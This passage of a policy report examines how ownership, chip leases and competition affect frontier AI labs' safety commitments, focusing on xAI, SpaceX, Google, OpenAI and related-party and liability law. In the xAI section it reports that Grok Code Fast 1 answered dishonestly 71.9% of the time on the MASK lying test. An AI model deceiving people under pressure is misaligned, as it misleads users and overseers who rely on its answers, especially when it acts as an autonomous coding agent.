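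The incentive to break the promise depends on what xAI would give up by pausing minus what the chips could earn from a customer such as Anthropic. Suppose xAI paused training for three months on half of the equipment it leases from Valor, and that this half accounts for half of the lease payments. xAI spends the first month finding a customer, then rents the chips out for 80% of what they cost to lease, which brings in $383 million over the remaining two months. Suppose also that launching the new model three months earlier would be worth $900 million.

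| $ million | Chips stand idle | Chips rented out after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value of launching three months earlier | 900 | 900 |
| Rent earned during a pause | 0 | 383 |
| Gain from breaking the promise | 900 | 517 |
| Loss needed to deter a breach, if the chance of detection is 50% | 1,800 | 1,034 |

Renting out the chips cuts the gain from a breach by more than 40%. The fine still has almost no effect, because at a 50% chance of detection it adds only $500,000 to the expected loss. In this example, xAI would keep its promise only if a breach would also cost it about $1 billion in lost customers, lost contracts or damages.

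xAI could instead use some of the chips to test the model that caused the pause. It would earn less rent, but the pause might end sooner. It could also keep serving existing versions of Grok, since a pause in training need not affect models already in use.

xAI may need Valor's permission to rent the chips to another company. SpaceX's prospectus mentions subleases among the arrangements with Valor but doesn't describe their terms. If every leading lab paused at once, many chips would come onto the market together and rents would fall, so renting helps most when one lab pauses alone. But then the customer may be a competitor that uses the chips to train its own frontier model, and the pause would do less to slow risky development overall.

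### Google DeepMind's record

DeepMind's managers tried to gain more authority by changing the company's legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the negotiations in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Such a board can catch mistakes but can't make the lab independent of Google. The episode shows that DeepMind could not change its relationship with its parent without the parent's agreement, but it doesn't show that Google broke a safety promise.

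The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 tested a specific promise. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish safety reports for major new models. It made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared these pledges with what Google published:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
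|---|---|
| 25 March | Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone, without a safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release experimental |
| About three weeks after release | Google published a six-page model card, a summary of how it had built and tested the model |
| Late June | A longer report appeared |
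| 29 August | Fortune reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

The first two dates come from *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The evidence therefore supports a complaint that Google published late and with too little detail, but it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

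Google itself had made these pledges, so the parent had signed on. The probability of detection, p, was also high, since journalists were asking about the report within days. But the pledges were voluntary and carried no fine, so the loss, L, was low, and Google risked little beyond criticism.

Google faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to running new evaluations when an update materially increased performance. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that a spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro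 with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the Deep Think update had already been running on the new model.

### xAI before and after the merger

xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. In August it published a framework with a numerical limit for release: a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

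About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, citing the company's own documents. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI as saying that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework had not made that exception. Gallagher also points out that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit.

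All of this happened before SpaceX bought xAI. The two versions of the framework on either side of the merger differ in several ways:

| | xAI (2025), 30 December | xAI, 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No figure; risk must be acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Honesty | Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | No figure |
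| Threats to model weights | A motivated thief not working for a state | Also insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
| Outside review | May give unredacted documents to vetted testers or government agencies | No separate section |
| Staff concerns | Anonymous reports about breaches, with protection from retaliation | Lists "employee escalation" as a way to find incidents |
| Regular assessment | Reviews before release | Also a full assessment at least once a year |

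The June version is stronger on the security of model weights and commits xAI to regular assessments, but it makes breaches harder for outsiders to detect. Anyone could compare 71.9% with the old honesty limit of 50%, whereas outsiders can't easily dispute xAI's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Although the old limit was very lax, allowing a model to be dishonest almost half the time, it could still expose a breach.

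xAI may have made these changes mainly for European regulators rather than because of the merger, since the June version borrows its terms and much of its approach from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. An overseer should obtain that justification and check whether it explains why xAI removed the numerical limits.

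### OpenAI's promise of compute

OpenAI's best-known promise to reserve compute is a useful comparison because OpenAI had no parent company. In July 2023 it promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never provided anything close to 20%.

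OpenAI's managers had the authority to keep this promise, but the team had no protection against them giving the chips to someone else. Outsiders couldn't monitor the promise because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute each team used.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI set no yearly minimum, so it could have postponed most of the compute to the fourth year. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours per quarter would have been easier to check.

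### Separating ownership from competition

Competition and ownership affect different parts of the test. Competition raises G, the gain from breaking a promise, for every lab with a strong rival. Ownership determines who can overrule the lab, who can withdraw its resources and who bears the loss. If ownership were the main cause of broken promises, independent labs should have a noticeably better record of keeping them than labs with parent companies.

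The public record doesn't show such a difference. OpenAI released Deep Research in early 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not a frontier model. Meta, which has complete control of its lab, drew criticism for a thin report on Llama 4. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, December 2025), in which a non-profit grades AI companies, covered both independent labs and members of larger groups. It found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

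More serious disputes have also arisen at labs without parent companies. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

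The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

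Competition also changed behaviour at Google. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, reports Mallaby's view that the incentives for gradual release collapsed once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Google already owned DeepMind when labs were releasing models more cautiously, so ownership alone can't explain the change.

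xAI should offer a better comparison, because the same lab existed before and after it acquired a parent. But Musk controlled it throughout, and other things changed at the same time. SB 53 took effect a month before the merger, and xAI adopted the terms of the EU code a few months after it. The clearest known breach, the release of Grok Code Fast 1, happened while xAI had no parent outside its own group.

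These cases suggest that competition is enough to make a lab weaken or break its promises, even without group ownership, but they don't show that ownership is harmless. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* advised DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. Poor coordination of this kind is more likely when a lab's promises pass through its parent. Better evidence of harm from ownership would be a dated recommendation from a lab's safety staff to delay a model, followed by an order from the parent to release it. None of the cases here includes such a record.

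### The case for a rich parent

A parent company can make a lab's safety commitments easier to keep by paying for tests that bring in no revenue and supporting the lab while it delays a launch. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule in August 2026. There is no evidence that Google delayed the model for safety reasons, but the delay shows that Alphabet could afford to wait. A lab that needed revenue from its next model to pay its suppliers would have had a stronger reason to release it early.

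A parent company also has more to lose than a lab on its own. If the law lets victims sue the parent, they are more likely to recover their losses, and Shavell's analysis implies that the prospect of paying will encourage more care. SpaceX has valuable government contracts and millions of Starlink customers, so a serious failure by Grok could damage businesses that xAI would not have had on its own.

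A lab that is independent of a parent company still depends on the people who fund it. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and compute providers will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud companies and its funding tied to revenue targets give this view some support. The Future of Life Institute had similar concerns about OpenAI and advised it to preserve its non-profit controls to protect against financial pressure. A lab with many investors and suppliers may have to renegotiate several contracts before it can accept a loss, whereas a single parent can decide to accept one on its own.

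These are good reasons not to treat every subsidiary as less safe than an independent lab. But a parent also has its own commercial interests. Axios reported that several Google employees had publicly attributed their resignations to an April 2026 agreement that lets the US military use the company's technology. A lab can lose staff it needs for safety work because of such decisions, even if its leaders had no part in them.

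A parent company's wealth supports a safety commitment only to the extent that the parent has agreed to spend it. An overseer could ask SpaceX to promise in writing to pay xAI's rent and wages through a three-month halt and to let xAI's safety staff decide when it ends. Based on its September figures, SpaceX could easily have covered the rent, so a refusal because of cost would be hard to justify.

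## Checking whether a deal between affiliates was fair and properly approved

When a parent supports its lab, it spends money in which outside shareholders have a stake. Those shareholders have four checks on related-party deals. Someone can compare the price with what unrelated parties would have agreed. Directors with no interest in the deal can decide on it without the others, and so can shareholders with no interest in it. If those checks fail, a shareholder can sue.

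### Finding an arm's-length price

The most developed pricing methods come from tax law, because a group could otherwise shift profits to low-tax countries by charging its subsidiaries artificial prices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets out five methods in its *Transfer Pricing Guidelines*.

| Method | How it works | Use for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Find what unconnected parties pay for the same thing | Chips that outsiders also rent |
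| Resale price | Take the price an affiliate charges outsiders and subtract a normal reseller's margin | Compute that an affiliate buys from the group and sells on |
| Cost plus | Take the supplier's cost and add a normal mark-up | A data centre built only for the lab |
| Transactional net margin | Compare the affiliate's net profit margin with that of similar independent companies | Routine services, such as running servers |
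| Profit split | Divide the joint profit according to what each side contributed | A shared product such as Macrohard, the agent project of xAI and Tesla |

The OECD prefers the first method where good comparisons exist, but the prices usually need adjusting. Suppose an affiliate leases 10,000 chips to a lab for three years at $2.00 per chip per hour, while unconnected suppliers rent out the same model for $2.20 to $2.60 on one-year contracts. The outside price includes electricity and data centre space, for which the lab pays another $0.40 per chip per hour under its lease. Outside suppliers would also take 10% off for a three-year commitment.

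| $ per chip-hour | Affiliate's lease | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | 2.00 | 2.20 to 2.60 |
| Electricity and space | +0.40 | Included |
| Discount for three years | Included | −10% |
| Comparable price | 2.40 | 1.98 to 2.34 |

After these adjustments, the lab pays $0.06 more per chip-hour than the most expensive outside supplier would charge. Its 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so it overpays by at least $5.3 million a year. Compared with the middle of the range of outside prices, it overpays by $21 million.

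SpaceX accounts for at least some of Valor's leases to xAI as loans, so an overseer can judge their price by comparing interest rates. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* that xAI also had secured notes outstanding at 12.5% interest. A lender financing $100 million of chips over five years would collect about $28 million a year at 12.5%, compared with $25 million at 8%. Valor's rate should be below 12.5% if the guarantee from SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries makes the leases safer than the notes. To calculate the actual rate, an overseer needs to know how much Valor advanced under each lease and when each payment falls due.

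### Tunnelling and propping

Tunnelling means moving value out of a company to the person who controls it, for example by selling him assets cheaply. Propping means moving value into a weak affiliate to keep it going. One transfer can be both if a controller takes money from a healthy company to rescue another in which he has a larger stake.

Musk owns about 20% of Tesla and about 40% of SpaceX, excluding restricted shares and options. If Tesla sold batteries to SpaceX for $100 less than they were worth, he would lose $20 through Tesla and gain $40 through SpaceX. He therefore has a financial incentive for Tesla to undercharge xAI, though that doesn't show that it has. Undercharging would harm Tesla's other shareholders and make the lab reliant on cheap supplies.

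In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Marianne Bertrand, Paras Mehta and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for tunnelling in the accounts of Indian business groups. They used each industry's performance to predict how much a company's profit should rise or fall, then checked where in the group the money appeared. Extra profit tended to move from companies in which the controlling family had a small financial stake to those in which it had a larger one. Much of this movement was in items outside normal operations, so an overseer should examine loans, write-offs and asset sales as well as supply contracts. Jordan Siegel and Prithwiraj Choudhury later disputed the finding in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2012), arguing that differences in business strategy could produce the same pattern.

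Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Vikram Nanda and Amit Seru's *Affiliated Firms and Financial Support* (2007) studies propping more directly by examining loans between companies in Indian groups. The loans typically went to financially weaker members. After the first bankruptcy in a group, the other members raised less outside finance, invested less and earned lower profits. A group may therefore rescue a weak member partly to protect the rest. If the same holds for AI groups, a parent might support a failing lab even when the lab's own prospects don't justify the cost.

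### The missing assurance on the Valor leases

SpaceX gave an assurance about the terms of its contracts with Tesla, but not about the terms of the Valor leases. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that this contrast suggests the lease terms may be worse than an unrelated party would have offered. If Valor charges too much, he said, the excess would work like a disguised dividend to an insider. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, called the arrangement the worst of its kind she had seen.

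SpaceX did not vouch for the price in its prospectus, but that omission doesn't show that the price was too high. SpaceX also gave no assurance about xAI's purchases from Tesla, so its lawyers may have been unwilling to vouch for contracts that xAI had signed as a separate company. That explanation fits the first two leases, which date from October 2025 and January 2026, but is less convincing for the third, which the xAI subsidiary signed in April, two months after SpaceX bought xAI. Or SpaceX may have had no close comparison for the price, because so few companies finance chips on this scale.

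Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla, which sells to xAI, said its dealings with Musk's companies were at the rates available to unaffiliated parties and that its audit committee had reviewed them. If that is accurate, xAI paid Tesla what another customer would have paid. There is no equivalent public statement from Valor, the other party to the leases, because it is private.

Even an explicit assurance would be only the company's own conclusion, so an overseer should ask for the evidence behind it, such as competing quotes, the date of the comparison and any adjustments.

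### Approval by SpaceX's directors

Under the policy SpaceX adopted when it listed, its audit committee must approve or reject most related-party deals. A committee member with an interest in a deal can't deliberate or vote on it. The policy doesn't require the committee to find that the price is fair. SpaceX said only that it expected the committee to consider the available facts that the committee deemed relevant.

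All three Valor leases predate the policy. Roytburg found that SpaceX had not disclosed whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on them. That question matters most for the April lease, because SpaceX's board may have had no role in the first two unless SpaceX guaranteed them. An overseer should request the minutes for each lease and each guarantee, since different boards may have approved them.

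The audit committee had two members at listing, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and was due to add a third within a year. Both met Nasdaq's independence test, but Musk has enough votes to elect every director. A committee can still negotiate seriously under those conditions, but its members know that Musk decides whether they keep their seats.

### Challenging a deal in a Texas court

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A shareholder who believes that directors harmed the company can sue on its behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The rules below, as SpaceX described them, make these suits difficult to bring.

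| Rule | Effect on a shareholder challenging a deal |
|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | The shareholder, or a group suing together, must hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price |
| Presumption in favour of directors | The shareholder must prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
| Protection for interested directors | A director's personal interest in the deal is not enough to establish liability |
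| Early ruling on independence | The company can ask a court to confirm at the outset that a committee is independent; a later challenge needs new facts |
| Choice of forum | Cases go to the Texas Business Court without a jury, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer them there |

Valor's funds and Alphabet each appear to own enough shares to sue alone. But Valor is the other party to the leases, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google is a customer of SpaceX's data centres. Smaller investors would have to organise a group to sue.

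SpaceX says its rules on where to sue are meant to make the application of Texas law more consistent, but it acknowledged that they could also discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warned that further challenges were possible.

There is a reasonable case for some threshold. Richard Tornetta, who sued over Musk's 2018 pay award at Tesla, owned nine shares. The case lasted more than seven years, and the trial court awarded his lawyers $345 million. When the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay award, it granted Tesla $1 in damages and reduced the lawyers' fee, according to Tesla. But a 3% threshold also excludes pension funds with billions of dollars invested.

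In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX before its listing to drop mandatory arbitration, the ban on class actions and the 3% threshold. It described lawsuits with merit as a legitimate way for shareholders to supervise a company. The Council's member funds have combined assets of about $5.2 trillion and would need to invest about 1% of that in SpaceX to reach the threshold together.

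These limits affect safety oversight too, because lawsuits can force a company to produce emails, minutes and testimony that no regulator has requested. If a dispute goes to arbitration, SpaceX's bylaws require the parties to seal their filings in any later court case about the result, as far as the law allows.

### How Tesla decided to invest in xAI

Tesla invested in xAI after its shareholders gave an unclear answer on whether it should. In July 2025, Musk wrote that Tesla would have invested long ago if it had been up to him, and promised a shareholder vote (Fortune, 2025). That November, shareholders voted on a non-binding shareholder proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reports that 1.06 billion votes favoured an investment, 916 million opposed it and more than 473 million abstained.

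Excluding abstentions, about 54% of votes favoured the proposal. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which cut support to about 43%, so the proposal failed. Those totals don't separate Musk's votes from everyone else's, so they don't show how independent shareholders voted.

Ten weeks later, on 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. The vote was advisory, so the board was free to do this. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) quotes Tesla as saying it invested on market terms consistent with those other investors in the same funding round had already agreed to. Those terms provide a comparable uncontrolled price, which is better evidence of fairness than a general assurance, but how good it is depends on who the other investors were. They included Valor and the chip maker Nvidia, which profits when xAI buys more chips,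 but also investors with less obvious conflicts, such as Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

A fair share price also doesn't show that Tesla should have bought the shares. To judge that, an overseer would want to know which directors approved the purchase and what else they considered doing with the money. Tesla has recorded that Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, took no part in decisions on Musk's pay. An overseer should look for the same kind of record for this purchase.

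Tesla made its $2 billion investment while some of its shareholders were suing Musk over xAI. In June 2024 a pension fund and two other shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging that Musk had breached his duty to Tesla by founding a competing AI company, recruiting Tesla's staff for it and diverting Nvidia chips from Tesla. They wanted him to hand his stake in xAI to Tesla. If they are right, Tesla paid for part of a business that it should already have had a claim to. The merger has since complicated any remedy by turning xAI's shares into SpaceX shares.

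SpaceX's investors would find it hard to bring a similar case. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to own competing businesses and waives the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to him. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to reconsider how broad that waiver was.

### The special committees

The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX received much closer review. By October 2026, both companies had formed special committees, which are small groups of directors whom a board appoints to handle a deal in which others have a conflict of interest. The committees excluded Musk, who acknowledged that he was "a conflicted party". TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, a Chinese news item based on unnamed sources, listed Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla, and Roelof Botha and Glein for SpaceX.

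On 3 December, Denholm told Tesla's annual meeting that Tesla, SpaceX and their advisers were still working through questions about a deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). When the talks ended four days later, Tesla dissolved its committee and dismissed the committee's advisers, as Berkowitz reported in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (2026). Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower, reducing its market value by about $195 billion.

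Berkowitz cautioned that the announcement might be a bargaining move, and an analyst he quoted still saw a chance of a deal. If talks resume, an overseer should check whether Tesla appoints the same directors and gives them the same power to refuse.

Requiring a majority of all Tesla shares gave weaker protection than requiring a majority of independent shareholders' shares. If Musk voted his 20% in favour, the deal would need just over 30 more percentage points, or about 38% of the other shares. A vote that excluded him would require more than half of them.

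Tesla's committee was also reviewing the companies' wider relationship. That committee has now been dissolved by Tesla, so the audit committee is again Tesla's main check on the smaller dealings that continue: battery sales, Macrohard and Terafab.

### Hong Kong's rules

Hong Kong's stock exchange relies less on lawsuits and more on advance approval. Its listing rules cover "connected transactions", meaning deals between a listed company and its directors, holders of at least 10% of its votes, or companies in which those people have at least 30% of the votes. Small deals are exempt, and larger ones generally require a written agreement and a public announcement.

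A deal that reaches 5% of the company on any of several measures, such as assets or market value, normally also needs a shareholder vote. Independent directors and an independent financial adviser must give their views before the vote, and anyone with a material interest in the deal must abstain. Long-running supply contracts need an annual spending cap and normally can't last longer than three years. Independent directors and the auditor review them every year.

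The Valor leases are a useful test of Hong Kong's rules, although SpaceX is not listed there. The leases would be connected transactions if Gracias has at least 30% of the votes in the Valor companies that own the chips. The exchange would probably add the three leases together, because the xAI subsidiary signed them with the same firm within 12 months. Their total payments are only about 1% of SpaceX's market value, but the $9 billion of debt that SpaceX recorded for them would exceed 5% of its assets unless those assets were above $180 billion. A vote would therefore have been likely before SpaceX's listing brought in new cash.

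Musk could still have decided the vote, because he would have to abstain only if he had a material interest in the leases, and a friendship with Gracias would not normally count as one. Tesla might fall outside the rules because Musk's 20% is below the 30% threshold, although the exchange can treat a company as connected anyway. American disclosure rules more reliably count Tesla as a related party, but Hong Kong's rules give outside shareholders more power over the deals they cover.

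Approval in advance has not always protected those shareholders. *Tunneling, Propping, and Expropriation* (2006), by Yan-Leung Cheung, Raghavendra Rau and Aris Stouraitis, examined Hong Kong deals from 1998 to 2000. It found that share prices reacted worse when companies announced connected transactions with their controlling shareholders than when companies announced similar deals at arm's length. The exchange has since revised its rules, but they don't cover the usual way of funding a lab inside a company. Tencent, which is listed in Hong Kong, needs no shareholder vote to move money from its games business to its own AI researchers.

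### Fair deals can still weaken safety

These checks all protect investors, and a deal can pass all of them while making a safety commitment harder to keep. Suppose SpaceX rents half of xAI's chips to an unconnected customer at the full market price and can't take them back for two years. The deal is fair to shareholders, but xAI's safety team may no longer have enough compute to test the next model.

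An unfair deal can improve safety. If Tesla gave xAI $100 million of batteries and xAI spent the savings on outside evaluators, Tesla's shareholders would have good grounds to object, even though the public might be safer. But xAI could just as easily spend the savings on a larger training run, so an overseer has to check how the lab uses the money as well as whether it paid a fair price.

Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so a shareholder suit is a poor remedy for a broken safety promise unless the breach also cost the company money. SpaceX's audit committee could approve a fourth Valor lease at a good interest rate without asking whether xAI could afford to leave the chips idle. An overseer who receives the committee's approval should therefore also ask for the contract and check what xAI would owe during a pause and who could take the chips.

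## Working out which company is legally responsible when safety fails

Shareholder suits protect investors, so members of the public harmed by a model need their own claim or a regulator that will act. Either way, the claimant or regulator has to identify the right company, and different companies can have similar names. xAI LLC published Grok's safety framework, the UK's privacy regulator is investigating X.AI LLC, and X.AI Holdings LLC is suing the European Commission. The first two may be the same company with its name spelled differently, so an overseer should record registration numbers as well as names.

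Asking five questions in order identifies the likely defendants. The table applies them to the sexualised images of real people, including children, that users made with Grok on X in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Question | Why it matters | Grok images on X |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | California and New York put their frontier AI duties on this company | xAI |
| Who released it? | Duties under the EU AI Act depend on who put the model on the market | xAI in its own app; X on the social network |
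| Who runs the service? | Platform laws apply to this company | X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, for Europe |
| Who controlled the decision? | A parent or an individual can be liable for their own acts | Musk controlled both companies; who approved the image feature is not public |
| Who can pay? | A judgment is worth little against a company without assets | SpaceX has the most money, but a claimant needs a legal ground to reach it |

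The answers to the last two questions depend on the date of the harm. Several authorities had already opened cases about the images when SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, so SpaceX can argue that it was not xAI's parent when the harm occurred.

### When an owner pays for its company's failure

SpaceX ordinarily isn't liable for claims against xAI because the two are legally separate companies. A court can set that separation aside and make SpaceX pay as xAI's owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

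American courts usually decide whether a company's owner is liable for it under the law of the state where the company is registered. X.AI Holdings gives its address as Carson City, Nevada. If it is a Nevada company, a claimant would have to prove that the owner governs it, that the two are inseparable, and that treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice. Owning all the shares is not enough. Useful evidence includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and a subsidiary with far too little money for the risks it runs.

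xAI's chip leases could help a claimant on the last point, since Valor may have first call on the equipment. But a listed parent with competent lawyers will usually keep proper records and separate accounts. Robert Thompson's 1991 survey of about 1,600 American cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a public company. A claimant is therefore unlikely to reach Musk by piercing SpaceX's veil. English law is stricter still. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court confined piercing to cases in which someone uses a company to evade an obligation that already exists.

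A claimant can avoid the problem by showing that the parent itself did something wrong. The leading American case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned pollution from a subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that the parent would be liable if it had run the plant itself, but not merely because it controlled the subsidiary. It pointed to a manager who worked only for the parent and had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic waste. The equivalent at SpaceX would be an executive with no job at xAI who ordered the release of a model.

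*Bestfoods* is less helpful when one person is an officer of both companies, because courts presume that the officer is acting for the subsidiary when dealing with its business. An instruction from Musk about Grok would therefore count as xAI's decision unless the claimant could show that he gave it on SpaceX's behalf. Musk could still be personally liable for a wrong he took part in, whichever company he was acting for.

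In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the British parent of a copper mining company over polluted water. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, saying that a parent may owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations, or if it publicly claims to supervise them and then fails to.

These rules discourage parent companies from signing their labs' safety commitments. If SpaceX signed xAI's framework, a claimant could use the signature as evidence that SpaceX had taken charge of safety. But not signing protects SpaceX only if it also leaves safety decisions to xAI, because a single documented order from SpaceX could support a direct claim against it.

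EU competition law gives a parent company less to gain from staying out of its subsidiaries' decisions. The law applies to an "undertaking", a business that acts as one economic unit, even if it contains several companies. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group had joined a cartel in a vitamin for animal feed, and the Commission fined them jointly with the parent. The Court of Justice held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercised decisive influence over it. The parent can rebut this presumption by proving that the subsidiary decided its own market conduct, but few parents have done so.

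The court later extended the presumption to Goldman Sachs, which for a time had held all the votes in a cable maker without owning all its shares. The presumption would apply to SpaceX because it owns all of xAI, but not to Musk, who holds 84.4% of SpaceX's votes. The Commission would need further evidence of his influence, such as his power to choose the board.

### How the EU treated X's owners in 2025

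The European Commission has already tried to apply this reasoning outside competition law. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), it fined the provider of X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The breaches concerned X's blue "verified" badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The choice of defendants is directly relevant to later AI cases, although none of the breaches involved Grok.

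According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission addressed the decision to four parties:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in the EU
- X Holdings Corp., which owned all of that company
- X.AI Holdings Corp., which owned all of X Holdings
- Elon Musk, the majority shareholder of X.AI Holdings

The DSA puts its duties on a platform's "provider". The Commission reasoned that a provider can be several legal entities forming a "single economic unit", and can include a controlling shareholder. It applied the *Akzo Nobel* presumption to the two holding companies. Table.Media's *DSA* (2026) reports that, for Musk, the Commission listed evidence of his "effective control" over X.

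The Commission held companies in X's chain of ownership liable, but not Musk's other companies. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla was among the four, and the fine did not take account of revenue from Musk's space and infrastructure businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). xAI's holding company was liable because it owned X, not because it developed a chatbot. SpaceX has since joined that chain of ownership, so by the same reasoning it would be liable for breaches after the merger.

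All four addressees have gone to court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, one by the two X companies, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk. According to the court notice for the second case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the single-unit doctrine is an exception to the principle of personal liability and cannot apply to the DSA without a mandate from legislators. It also argues that the Commission did not prove that the four formed one unit, and that part of the fine covers a period before X.AI Holdings existed.

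The point about the legislators' mandate is somewhat persuasive, because the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in the same year as the DSA, expressly defines an undertaking to include linked companies under common control, and the DSA has no such definition. The Commission's best answer is that if "provider" meant only the company that ran the website, a group could keep that company's turnover low and make a fine tied to it almost meaningless. Until the EU courts decide, an overseer should treat the liability of X's owners under the DSA as unsettled.

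### The provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The company that trained the model is therefore not always the provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include examples with unnamed companies, and the table applies those examples to members of the Musk group.

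| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| xAI trains Grok and offers it to Europeans in its own app | xAI |
| SpaceX has xAI train a model, then sells it under SpaceX's name | SpaceX |
| xAI supplies a model to X outside the EU, and X builds it into a service for Europeans | xAI, unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU; then X |
| Tesla retrains Grok with more than a third of the compute used for the original | Tesla, for its modifications |

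The Commission's examples apply whether or not the companies are affiliates, so transfers within a group do not seem to be exempt. A group could try to choose which of its companies counts as the provider by writing a contract that excludes the EU. Suppose xAI gave X a model on condition that nobody used it in the EU, and X offered it there anyway. Under the guidelines' wording, X would become the provider, even though it might have no record of how xAI trained the model. If the same managers ran both companies, a regulator could argue that the exclusion was a sham. The guidelines do not settle that point, and they do not bind the courts.

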